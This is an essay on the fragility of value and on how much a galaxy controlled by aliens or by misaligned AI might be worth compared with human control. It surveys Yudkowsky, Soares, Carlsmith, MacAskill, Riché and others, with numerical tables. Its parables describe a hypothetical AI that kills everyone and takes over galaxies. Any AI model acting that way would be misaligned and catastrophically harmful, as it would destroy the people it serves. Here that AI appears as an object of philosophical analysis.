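If we judge civilizations by the values we would hold after reflection, it matters how much value is lost when a civilization's values differ slightly from those. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that nearly all of it may be lost, and that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would "contain almost nothing of worth". He gave three examples of minds that have almost all of our values but lack one.

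The first mind lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but doesn't care whether it really does so, so it gives itself the feeling alone, as an experience machine would. The third cares about everything we care about except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them.

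Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer isn't making a mistake by its own standard, so some readers are wrong to expect it to notice one. It picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and nothing about being intelligent would lead it to pick another. He also doesn't expect boredom to be universal, because most goal-directed minds would explore for as long as exploring was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found.

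Yudkowsky's claim is partly about how the components of value combine. Suppose a galaxy's worth depends on ten features, each scored from 0 to 1. A galaxy that lacks one feature and has the other nine in full is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but nothing if its worth is their product. Small shortfalls also matter more in a product. A galaxy that scores 0.9 on every feature has an average of 0.9 but a product of about 0.35. Yudkowsky's position lies in between, since he says that some losses would destroy all value and others would not. An alien galaxy without music might be worth nearly as much as ours, while one without consciousness would be worth nothing.

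*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) also sets out an argument from optimisation. Suppose an AI's goal is close enough to ours that it would make the same ordinary choices we would. The AI then searches a vastly larger range of possibilities and picks whatever scores highest by its own goal. In such extreme cases, the two goals may no longer match at all. For example, sweetness is a fair guide to which fruits are worth eating, but the sweetest substance a chemist could make would not be food. Similarly, the arrangement of matter that an AI likes best might be no better, by our standard, than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why the two goals diverge.

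### Cosmopolitanism as a human value

People who would welcome strange aliens often expect the aliens to feel the same way. Soares wrote his 2023 essay on cosmopolitan values largely to dispute this. In its first parable, travellers from Earth meet the Ant Queen's Horde and greet its drones as brethren. The drones reply that they would love to murder the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses, but they offer to trade instead because the humans are too powerful. When the humans ask whether the drones are sentient, the drones say that the queen is, but they can't see why it matters. The drones reply "that's a you thing" when the humans suggest that surely everything sentient comes to see that other sentient beings matter too.

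The queen could know everything about human feelings and, without being confused, still want the humans' resources. This is why Soares counts cosmopolitanism, or concern for all sentient beings, as a human value. Relatedly, *Value is Fragile* argues that people who try to set aside their human values to appreciate alien minds give up only the values that look obviously human. The aliens they imagine are still conscious, enjoy themselves, learn and choose, because the people imagining them care about those things.

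In a second parable, an AI engineer takes comfort in thinking that an AI's values will probably be complex, since he values complexity himself. The AI then kills everyone, along with any young alien civilizations it reaches, and fills galaxies with human-shaped puppets. The puppet shows are extremely complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but they have no audience. Even the AI isn't watching, because it never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart.

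Yudkowsky and Soares reprinted this parable in 2025 with a restatement of the argument. They argue that a cosmopolitan can consistently object to most of the goals that a superintelligent AI might have, because most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. Such a mind, once in control, would probably take all the resources within reach, so that no other civilization could exist in its part of the universe. Someone who wants a varied universe therefore can't give control of it to a mind that would make it uniform, which they call "a cosmic paradox of tolerance". They accept that a mature civilization with the right safeguards might one day choose to create some intolerant minds for variety. They also think that fixing the values of twenty-first-century humans in place for ever would be dystopian.

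The paradox explains how someone can welcome every kind of mind as a neighbour and still dread being ruled by most of them. It does less to show what an intolerant civilization's own galaxies are worth. The Ant Queen's galaxies are bleak mainly because she may be the only one there who feels anything. If her drones were conscious and happy, they would be just as dangerous, but a judge might value their galaxies at 0.8 each. Suppose three of every ten galaxies they occupied were taken from civilizations that would have made them worth 1 each. Ten galaxies would then bring a gain of 8 and a loss of 3, so the horde's expansion would still be worth 0.5 per galaxy. The minds that evolution or AI training is likely to produce may also be more tolerant than "most possible minds".

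### Is this species preference under another name?

Barnett suspects that people prefer human control simply because they are attached to their species, and judging every galaxy by human values seems open to that charge. Soares replies that humans can hold values that aren't about humans. The wish that no child anywhere should go hungry exists only in particular people's heads, but it is about children rather than the people who hold it.

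Soares is not a speciesist in the usual sense. He would value a galaxy of aliens just as highly if they had the friendships, discoveries and pleasures that humans would have had, but he would think that almost everything had been lost if humans turned themselves into software that felt nothing.

The reply works less well against a subtler version of the charge. A galaxy of conscious aliens might relive one perfect afternoon for ever and never tire of it. *Value is Fragile* implies that such a galaxy is nearly worthless because it lacks novelty, though an impartial hedonist might give it an *r* above 1. Yudkowsky himself describes the human need for novelty as just one algorithm that evolution happened to give us. The aliens don't have this need and aren't missing anything they want, so the low verdict rests on a peculiarity of human psychology.

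Yudkowsky could answer that the hedonist's standard exists in a human brain too. This is true, and nobody can judge without using some standard of their own, but some human standards may still be fairer to aliens than others. Someone who thinks repetition is bad can still ask whether it is bad for those who don't mind it, and may change their mind after reflection. Soares's reply therefore shows that the view isn't speciesist, but not that its supporters would keep all their current values after the reflection they recommend.

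### How small "us" can become

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the argument for fragility to other humans. If slightly different values ruin a future, and other people's values differ slightly from one's own, then perhaps other people would ruin it too. The argument from optimisation sets no minimum on how different two sets of values must be for this to happen.

Some of Yudkowsky's own examples support the worry. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. If they still thought so after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be little better than paperclip maximizers. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians (who aim only to reduce suffering) have similar brains and cultures and often read the same blogs, but given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the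 second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might think the other had wasted the galaxies.

Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a route through a city centre and then separate. Nearly all the theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they reach very different conclusions when followed further. Soares expects AI goals to go wrong because he thinks the first AI minds will have many conflicting drives, and their eventual goals will depend on exactly how each mind resolves those conflicts. Carlsmith points out that this description also fits human minds quite well.

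Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that the future will be good only if I control it. And because reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change my values slightly, the only trustworthy ruler would be me at this exact moment. Carlsmith neither accepts this conclusion nor attributes it to Yudkowsky, but he argues that Yudkowsky's assumptions lead in this direction unless something stops them.

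The challenge matters for the value ratio because human control would mostly mean control by other people. Suppose a judge values a galaxy at 1 if people who share her reflective values run it. Suppose also that such people would control 1% of humanity's resources, and humans with somewhat different values would control the other 99%. Then *r* depends heavily on how far values can differ from hers before a galaxy is worth much less to her.

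| Where value drops | Galaxy run by other humans | Galaxy run by aliens | Human control on average | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, as values differ more | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.901 | 0.78 |
| Sharply, between humans and aliens | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.01 |
| Sharply, between the judge and everyone else | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.50 |

Fragility makes alien control look much worse than human control only in the second row. In the third row, value is at least as fragile, but the judge has much less reason to prefer humans to aliens, because humans would waste nearly all of their galaxies too. Anyone who uses fragility to argue for human control therefore needs a reason to think the sharp drop in value comes between humans and aliens, not among humans.

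### What humans have in common

One such reason is that humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and grow up in similar ways. Yudkowsky also expects reflection to bring people closer together. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes, which would disappear if people knew more, and others rest on impulses people wish they didn't have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because they loved everyone.

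Carlsmith replies that strong agreement after reflection is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Much of what people want, such as status or the success of their own families, also brings them into conflict, even when their values have the same form. Bob and Sally, for example, each want good things for themselves. If these wishes are easy to satisfy, there may be plenty of resources left for everyone's wider aims, but the same could be true of an AI's wishes.

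CEV itself needs less agreement than this, because it would act only on the wishes that people share. A shared wish to prevent murder and torture would rule out some terrible futures. But it wouldn't settle how to use a billion galaxies, where small differences in values would matter most.

### Fairness and boundaries

Another way to stop "us" from shrinking is to give other people a say even if their choices would be worse by one's own standard. Programmers who could build a CEV could extrapolate only themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they shouldn't, and explains why by imagining that al-Qaeda is building the AI, with programmers cautious enough to fear making a mistake that future Muslims would regret. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But they could advise him to extrapolate everyone,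 and he could give them the same advice, so Yudkowsky follows it himself.

He admits that this could turn out badly. If 80% of people remained selfish after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He would let someone check the result and switch the AI off, but he wouldn't let the programmers adjust the result to suit themselves.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith asks why this fairness should end with humanity. He imagines that by the time anyone builds a CEV, we share the world with many intelligent AI systems that are moral patients and have very different values. Leaving them out because they aren't human would be speciesist, and if we left them out because their values would make the future worse by our standard, the same reason would apply to many humans. The charge of speciesism is much stronger here than against Soares, since someone who cares about all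 sentient beings may still give only humans a say.

Carlsmith thinks that human ethics includes what he calls niceness, which gives some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it. This weight has to be limited, since nobody should help a sadist torture. Much of niceness is respecting boundaries. As an example, he imagines a human sect whose members are kind and law-abiding and spend their money on making paperclips. Most people would tolerate them, as they tolerate stamp collectors. He then supposes that the sect becomes so rich and influential, by honest means, that most of the universe will end up as paperclips, though everyone else keeps a large and secure share.

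Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from a paperclip maximizer killing everyone, because the sect has attacked nobody and the distant galaxies were never really ours. It is more like losing a race to settle empty land. Similarly, a visitor who woke up in a peaceful alien civilization devoted to paperclips, with no suffering and little happiness, should probably leave it mostly alone, even if the visitor could take over.

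Respect for boundaries affects what we may do about a paperclip galaxy but doesn't raise its value, which remains close to zero. Niceness can affect *r*, however, if the judge thinks it good in itself that others get what they want. A judge who values an alien galaxy at 0.1 for its happiness and beauty might add 0.2 because its inhabitants have the life they chose, giving *r* = 0.3.

### How sharply value falls

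Value may also be less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet AI systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A mind that learned its values from humans might get many details slightly wrong without losing a whole component. This is a good objection to the three examples in *Value is Fragile*, each of which removes something entirely. It is weaker against the argument from optimisation, because face generators produce typical faces and don't search for the most extreme face possible.

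Two of the three examples also seem to overstate the loss. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, but he thinks a universe full of people enjoying them would be much better than one full of paperclips. A universe that endlessly repeats one wonderful experience also seems much better than paperclips. A judge who agrees might value either future at 0.2 or 0.5, but probably not at zero. The case for a total loss is much stronger when nobody is conscious.

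The most frightening versions of the argument assume that a single agent will optimise the whole universe without opposition. Carlsmith notes that people have never had identical values and have relied partly on checks and balances. If many groups share a galaxy, a judge whose own group has a tenth of it can count on at least 0.1, provided the others do nothing worse than waste their shares. But sharing power doesn't guarantee anything good, since a civilization of competing staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers would have a balance of power and still be nearly worthless.

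A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* argues that living among agents with different values isn't bad in general, even for a selfish person. If it were, population growth would be bad for us, since each new person has different values and reduces our share of power. Yet the commenter doubts that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The comparison is reasonable for people who live and trade together, but it is weak evidence about galaxies that other civilizations control beyond our reach, because we would get none of the benefits of living and trading with those civilizations.

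Very good futures could be likely even if only a narrow range of possible futures is very good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers build them deliberately. A civilization that aims at what we would value on reflection could reach it in the same way. Aliens with other aims would be unlikely to reach it by accident, so their galaxies would be worth much to us only if they came to hold aims close to ours after their own reflection, or if we cared enough about them getting what they want.

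## Whether other civilizations would come to share our values

An impartial hedonist and a judge whose reflective values include novelty could differ a hundredfold about the value of the aliens who relive one perfect afternoon for ever. If reflection eventually led all capable minds to the same values, the aliens and both judges would want the same things, and this gap would close. Otherwise, the gap could remain however long everyone reflects.

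There are three main reasons to expect other civilizations to resemble ours. There may be moral truths that any careful thinker would find, civilizations that cross space may have faced pressures similar to ours, and we may have no evidence that humanity is unusual.

### Moral truths that any mind might find

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If moral truths are like truths of arithmetic, aliens should be as likely to discover them as we are. A galaxy run by aliens who had found these truths and acted on them would be about as good as one run by humans who had done the same.

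Even if there are moral truths, other civilizations may not come to believe them. Some realists think moral facts have no effect on the physical world, in which case evolved brains would come to believe them only by luck. Others think we detect moral facts through capacities such as empathy, so a species without empathy might miss them as a blind species misses colour. Still others think anyone who reasons consistently is committed to them. This view gives the most support to convergence, though it isn't clear which kinds of mind reason in the required way.

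A further problem is that even people who know the moral truth may not act on it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, and Fin Moorhouse argue that for a very good future to come about through agreement, most people with power would have to reach the right moral view and be motivated by it. They think this is more likely if moral realism is true, but far from guaranteed. They expect the true morality to seem weird to most people, so it would probably demand things that people don't already want.

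Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. Internalists think it does. If they are right, people who suspect that the moral truth will demand sacrifices have a reason not to look for it, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If so, a whole civilization could learn the moral truth and carry on as before. For example, the aliens who prize symmetrical crystals might agree that happiness is what matters but keep making crystals.

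People are more likely to follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion if they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few people want this, and that most want particular things, such as helping the poor or supporting a friend, and would go on wanting them whatever they learned about ethics. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger.

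One form of realism would make motivation much less of a problem. If goodness is a property of experiences, and we are directly aware of that property when we have them, then any creature that had a good experience would be inclined to think it good. Conscious aliens might then come to seek the same experiences as humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but say nobody should be confident in it. An AI that has no experiences would not be motivated in this way. Conscious beings might also never seek out the best experiences, because those might be possible only for minds very unlike their own.

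Tyler John, an AI researcher with a doctorate in philosophy, put rough numbers on these requirements in a written debate that Tremlett (2025) hosted, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. John gave a 1 in 10,000 chance to some form of moral or religious realism being true, 20% to starting conditions that would let people converge on it, 30% to this happening before other values became permanent, and 40% to people being strongly moved by the result. Multiplied together, these give 2.4 in a million. Most of John's pessimism comes from the first number. Raising it to 50% and keeping the other three would give 1.2%, which is still low but 5,000 times higher.

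### Reflection without moral truths

If there are no such truths, minds will agree only if their starting points and ways of reflecting happen to lead to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles in slightly different directions, they end up far apart. Humans may seem to agree as much as they do because they haven't yet reflected very far. Aliens would also have different starting points from ours.

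People also have to decide how to reflect on their values. They can give more weight to their first intuitions or to simple theories, and they can limit how far their values may move from where they began. An anti-realist can't easily say that one of these procedures is correct for everyone, because that would require the kind of objective standard that anti-realists doubt.

The growth of moral agreement on Earth is weak evidence that aliens would share our values, because human societies trade with, imitate and coerce one another. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Civilizations that have never met can't pressure each other in this way. People also agree that health and wealth are valuable partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought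 expects this agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more directly. For example, a life designed for the greatest pleasure might contain very few desires to satisfy.

Different civilizations might still come to share some values. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who rejects moral realism, said in Tremlett's symposium that he expects people to converge on preventing unnecessary suffering when doing so requires little sacrifice. He expects them to keep disagreeing about population ethics and about whether pleasure or satisfied desire is what matters. If aliens who feel pain reached the same minimal agreement, the worst alien futures would become less likely, but the aliens could still use most of their resources for purposes that a human would consider worthless.

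Tremlett suggested that religions and ideologies that forbid rivals and seek converts may displace tolerant ones, so a civilization whose members all agree may have settled on extreme views that they will not reconsider. If so, agreement among aliens would not be a sign that they had reflected well.

### Pressures that every civilization faces

The researcher Maxime Riché argues for similarity without relying on moral truths. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), he sets out the "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis", which holds that humanity's space-faring civilization would produce about as much expected value per unit of resources as other such civilizations, meaning that *r* for aliens is close to 1.

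Riché's case concerns a narrow group of aliens, the few individuals who may shape what each of the most important civilizations becomes. The most important civilizations are those that take the most space. On Earth, he guesses, these individuals might be the ten to ten thousand people with the most influence over AI. They emerge from a series of contests between forms of life, planets, species, regions, states, companies and finally people, and each contest narrows the range of likely winners. In most places, the first life to reach space is probably carbon-based and dependent on water, and the species that gets there probably lives on land and in groups and learns from its neighbours.

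Some of these pressures would also shape values. Evolved aliens may well feel something like pain and affection, and among social animals the risk of a bad reputation discourages cheating. Large projects fail when too many people take without contributing, so any society that completes them needs norms against freeloading. War and self-inflicted climate disasters would eliminate some of the civilizations that never learned to cooperate. The survivors would probably understand fairness, and many might care about it.

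But a civilization that cooperates because cooperation is useful may stop when it no longer is. In a related example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob wants books only because being well read is useful to him, so Alice will end up with far more. Humans have strong norms of fairness among themselves and still keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions on farms. The value of a distant galaxy may depend mostly on how its owners treat beings who can neither reward nor punish them, including any minds they create. Selection for cooperation among equals gives little assurance that they would treat such beings well.

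Social animals on Earth don't all seem equally kind. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the essayist Brian Tomasik, who suggests that a species that replaced us might be more compassionate if it resembled bonobos, and much less so if it resembled chimpanzees or killer whales. Bonobos and chimpanzees are close relatives, and both live in groups. Tomasik adds that a species could limit fighting through authoritarian rule or strong group loyalty, without caring about outsiders.

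Anthony DiGiovanni notes that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to other people and partly to animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. It is hard to tell from the history of one species whether impartial concern is a normal result of economic development or a peculiarity of a few cultures.

Competition to expand could make civilizations alike in a way few people would welcome. A civilization that worries about causing suffering may stop to check before it settles a new star, and so expand more slowly than one without that worry. If speed decides who gets the most space, the largest civilizations will tend to have few scruples. Humans who competed would face the same pressure, and *r* could then approach 1 simply because human control had become less valuable.

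### Assuming that humanity is average

In Tremlett's symposium, Riché said the strongest single argument for his hypothesis is that we know very little about how human or alien ancestry would affect what a civilization does in the far future. He therefore starts from the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that we are typical until we have evidence otherwise. To overturn it, someone would have to show that humanity is unusual in a way that affects the value of what its descendants eventually create.

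The principle is reasonable if the standard of judgement has no special connection with either side. But suppose someone from Naples must choose between a meal cooked there and one cooked in a randomly chosen city, knowing nothing else about them. She has no reason to think cooks in Naples are more skilled than average, but she has some reason to expect to enjoy their food more. Similarly, Lukas Finnveden, whom Riché also quotes, says that if moral anti-realism is true, humans are more likely than aliens to share your values because you are human. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz likewise expect our reflective preferences to depend partly on human culture and brains.

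This objection applies to someone who judges by her own reflective values, but not to a moral realist who thinks humans and aliens are equally likely to find the truth, or to someone who gives alien ideals the same weight as human ones. For the person judging by her own values, shared ancestry is evidence in favour of humans. Nobody knows how strong this evidence is, and Finnveden thinks some convergence of goals may weaken it.

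Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that every advanced civilization would reach her values, and a 20% chance that they are peculiar to humans, which would make alien galaxies worth nothing to her. If humans would realise her values equally well in both cases, then *r* is 0.8, which favours human control only slightly.

Riché accepts that his hypothesis could fail for people who care only about their own precise values, but only if alien values vary more widely than human ones and humans succeed in passing their values on to the civilization they build. If humans don't pass on their values, shared ancestry might make little difference after a few million years.

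He also excludes misaligned AI. In his view, humans and aliens are both samples of the intelligent species that might build space-faring civilizations, and aliens have some chance of aligning their own AI with good values. With a misaligned AI, alignment has already failed, so he doesn't expect it to produce the same value. MacAskill is more sympathetic to extending something like the mediocrity principle to civilizations that AI builds.

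### When most outcomes are worth little

Mogensen said in the symposium that he finds it fairly plausible that evolution doesn't tend to produce a technological culture like ours. If so, such civilizations are rare, and each may owe its existence to an unusual series of accidents. They could still be similar, since the rare conditions that produce them might also make them alike, but our own history would be a less reliable guide to theirs.

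Accidents of history matter more if some outcomes are much better than others. In the symposium, John cited his essay "Power Laws of Value", which argues that a few of the things people might want to create may be many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as 430 rat brains, and it would be a coincidence if either one human brain or 430 rat brains were the best possible use of that material. An advanced civilization could build many other kinds of minds, but humans are fond of human minds and may mostly make more of those. John expects a space-faring civilization from Earth to achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value.

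In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that few moral views would make a very good future easy to reach. If value rises in proportion to resources, reaching such a future requires a civilization to use most of the resources within reach, and in close to the best way. A very good future can also be hard to reach on a view that limits how much good a future can contain. If that view counts good and bad things separately, with a similar limit for each, the bad things in one star system out of 10²² could prevent the future from achieving even half of its possible value.

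They also describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, free, happy and at peace, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. Even this future could lose much of its possible value if, for example, its people misunderstood what makes a life go well.

MacAskill doubts the more extreme versions of this conclusion. In the symposium, he said his common-sense intuitions reject the idea that a happy society confined to the solar system achieves less than one part in 10²² of all possible value. A future can also fall far short of the best possible one without being bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that our own world, even with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

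If value is this concentrated, most human futures fall short, as do most alien ones. John told MacAskill that he was probably one of at most a handful of people with his exact values. So concentrated value, like fragility, supports human control only if humans are more likely than aliens to find the few outcomes that matter.

### Equal expectations and unequal results

John told Riché that the similarity hypothesis seemed implausible because the best futures are much better than middling ones, and because John has some control over what humans do but none over what aliens do. Riché replied that his hypothesis is about expected value, not how much difference a person can make.

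A model from *No Easy Eutopia* helps to separate these points. As in the earlier example of fragility, a galaxy's value is the product of its scores, here for five qualities. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score is 0.5 and the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031.

Applied separately to a human galaxy and an alien one, the model gives each an expected value of 0.031 before anyone learns anything about either, so *r* is 1. Yet there is a 44% chance that one will be at least ten times as valuable as the other, and a 14% chance that one will be at least a hundred times as valuable. John's large differences are therefore compatible with Riché's hypothesis. They mean that *r* could change a great deal once we learned something about the aliens or about our own future.

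If humans raise the average score of one of the five qualities from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected value of a human galaxy rises to 0.0375.

| What the judge knows | Human galaxy | Alien galaxy | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either civilization | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1 |
| Humans have improved one score and aliens have not | 0.0375 | 0.031 | 0.83 |
| Humans and aliens have both improved one score | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 1 |
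| Humans score 0.8 on everything and aliens score 0.4 | 0.328 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

Human effort adds about 0.006 per human galaxy, whatever alien galaxies are worth. We can influence only our own civilization, which is a good reason to direct our efforts there. But this doesn't show that our civilization is better than others, because aliens have the same kind of influence over theirs.

MacAskill raised a related difficulty for Riché. Suppose our civilization has value V, and by working together we could raise it to V+ or lower it to V−. It seems arbitrary to assume that aliens are worth V rather than V+ or V−. MacAskill suggested comparing our prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilization, and said we could reasonably conclude that ours were quite a bit better or worse. Presumably some aliens try to improve their futures too, so our efforts would put us above average only if we tried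 harder or had more success than aliens usually do.

Riché answered that the difficulty is small if V, V+ and V− differ by less than about 1%. He agreed that the difference could become large for people choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. But he also expects a few people with that kind of influence to shape each civilization. By the time they made their decisions, they would know something about their own civilization that they didn't know about the others, so his hypothesis is least secure when it would matter most to those decisions.

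### Whether only humans would agree

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities under good conditions for reflection. Minds with different preferences might hardly ever converge on the right values and act on them. Humans might generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems. Or a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AI systems might converge.

Many people believe that only humans would converge on the right view, and this possibility is the strongest reason to prefer human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is less likely than it seems. If only a very narrow range of futures is very good, shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to it. Something else would have to lead them there, such as unusually strong arguments for the right view, and it would probably lead other minds there too. This reasoning depends on the range being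 narrow, so someone who would be content with a wide range of futures might think that humans share enough values to reach one but aliens don't.

The value ratio depends heavily on how likely the two kinds of convergence are. In the following invented example, the best possible use of a galaxy has a value of 1.

| Possibility | Human galaxy | Alien galaxy | Probability, judge A | Probability, judge B |
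|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any convergence | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 60% | 60% |
| Only humans converge | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 10% | 30% |
| Humans and aliens converge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 10% |

Judge A gets an expected value of about 0.20 for a human galaxy and 0.15 for an alien one, so *r* is about 0.75. For judge B, *r* is about 0.25. Both think that convergence will probably fail, but this has almost no effect on either ratio, because so little value is at stake if it does. The ratio depends mainly on how likely aliens are to converge with us if humans converge at all. The first row has much effect on *r* only for someone who, like John, is nearly certain that there will be no convergence.

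## Estimates of the value of foreign control, including negative ones

The probabilities for Judges A and B were invented, but a few researchers have published their own guesses, usually on a forum with a warning that they are rough. Christiano's guess that misaligned AI would be about a quarter as valuable as aligned AI is near the top of the range, and at least one guess is negative.

### Soares's odds

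Soares gives the most detailed guesses, in the 2022 essay that sorts futures into seven bins. "Weak Utopia", just below "Strong Utopia", loses more than 5% of the possible value but is still at least as good as filling space with glorious human civilizations. A "Pretty Good" future is at least as good as filling space with the lives of fairly happy people of 2022. The two "Meh" bins are worse than that but no worse than empty space, and they differ in whether the future contains much conscious experience. A "Weak Dystopia" is worse than empty space, though not nearly as bad as physics allows.

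Soares gave odds for each bin under several kinds of control. Each column below is a separate set of odds, and "~0" means a chance above zero but under 0.5%.

| Outcome | Humans with aligned superintelligence | Humans who never build it but keep control | Aliens with aligned superintelligence | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 | 10 | 1 | ~0 |
| Weak Utopia | ~0 | 50 | 1 | ~0 |
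| Pretty Good | ~0 | 2 | 40 | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | ~0 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Unconscious Meh | ~0 | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| Weak Dystopia | ~0 | 1 | 5 | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

He calls the numbers off-the-cuff and expects he would find some of them inconsistent if he thought longer. The numbers in the first column are close to true by definition, because they cover the case where humans have solved every problem in getting AI to pursue what they would ideally want.

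Soares rates the alien column as mediocre partly because he doubts that most advanced aliens are sentient. He puts the odds that many advanced species are sentient, as opposed to few, at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, and sees a one-in-four chance that his thinking about this contains a huge mistake. He regards consciousness as an accident of our evolutionary history that intelligence doesn't require. To show that something can steer the world without consciousness, he imagines a time machine that performs random actions and restarts history unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. The machine would produce that outcome, and would seem to overcome every obstacle, without thinking.

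He also warns against inferring inner life from behaviour. If people always silently said "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing, a dog's sneeze would be no evidence that the dog did the same, even though dogs sneeze for the same reasons as people. The warning is fair, and the time machine does show that something can steer outcomes without feeling anything. But real aliens would have brains or something like them, and neither example indicates how often such brains feel anything. Soares says that he has not given his full argument.

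He rates misaligned AI below aliens in his table because its goals would not come from evolution, as theirs would, and so would be less likely to overlap with ours. He also thinks consciousness is much rarer among AI systems than among aliens. He is about 90% confident that if someone built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AI systems, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

Soares expects conscious aliens to be responsible for both the best and the worst non-human futures, because aliens who share some of our concerns are more likely to produce things we care about, including things we hate. He guesses that this overlap with our values helps on balance.

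### From odds to a value ratio

Turning the alien odds into a value ratio requires a score for each bin. Soares gives none, so both sets of scores below are invented. The first treats a Pretty Good future as a tenth as valuable as the best one, and the second as a thousandth, which fits Tyler John's view that the best uses of resources are far better than good ones.

| Outcome | Odds | First score | Odds × first score | Second score | Odds × second score |
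|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak Utopia | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pretty Good | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Conscious Meh | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Unconscious Meh | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak Dystopia | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Total | 92 | | 5.2 | | 1.137 |

Dividing the totals by 92 gives average values of about 0.06 and 0.01. Humans with aligned superintelligence score almost exactly 1, so these are also the value ratios. On the first scoring, most of the value comes from the large chance of a Pretty Good future. On the second, 88% of it comes from the 1-in-92 chance of a Strong Utopia. The same odds therefore give ratios that differ by a factor of nearly five. Learning what ordinary alien civilizations are like would help improve the first estimate, while learning how often aliens achieve something close to the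 best possible future would do more to improve the second.

Humans who kept control but never built superintelligence would get 0.48 on the first scoring and 0.21 on the second. The ratio for aliens rises to about 0.12 or 0.06 if these humans are the baseline.

Soares writes that alien control would lose "orders of magnitude" of value compared with control by those unassisted humans. His odds don't quite support this, because even if the two utopias were equally valuable and all other bins were worth nothing, alien control would be worth about one thirty-eighth as much as human control. The loss would be bigger only if alien dystopias were bad enough to cancel much of the good.

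For misaligned AI, the 1 : 9 odds give a ratio of 0.001 on the first scoring and 0.00001 on the second. But the "~0" entries could matter more than the others, because a 0.4% chance of a Strong Utopia, rounded to "~0", would add 0.004 to either figure. The table therefore supports a ratio very close to zero, but not a precise value.

The alien figures also depend on how one values minds that feel nothing. Soares guesses that the most common advanced aliens are "unconscious brethren", who feel nothing but turn galaxies into something strange and wonderful. He thinks humans might decide on reflection that such galaxies are much better than empty ones. A hedonist would score futures with unconscious aliens at zero. If those futures made up half of the 40 chances of a Pretty Good future, the first ratio would fall from 0.057 to 0.035.

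Soares suspects that the future would be better if we met aliens than if we were alone, even though humans would have less space. Much of the benefit would come from interaction between the two civilizations. If he is right, the first few galaxies that aliens hold could be worth more to us than if we held them ourselves, while the billionth would be worth very little. An average ratio does not show this difference.

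### Greenblatt and Dai on misaligned AI

In an online discussion in 2024, Greenblatt compared human control and AI control with a future he controlled himself. He guessed that human control would lose "like 1⁄3 of the value" and that with AI "it's more like 1⁄9 of the value", but said he was incredibly unconfident in these numbers.

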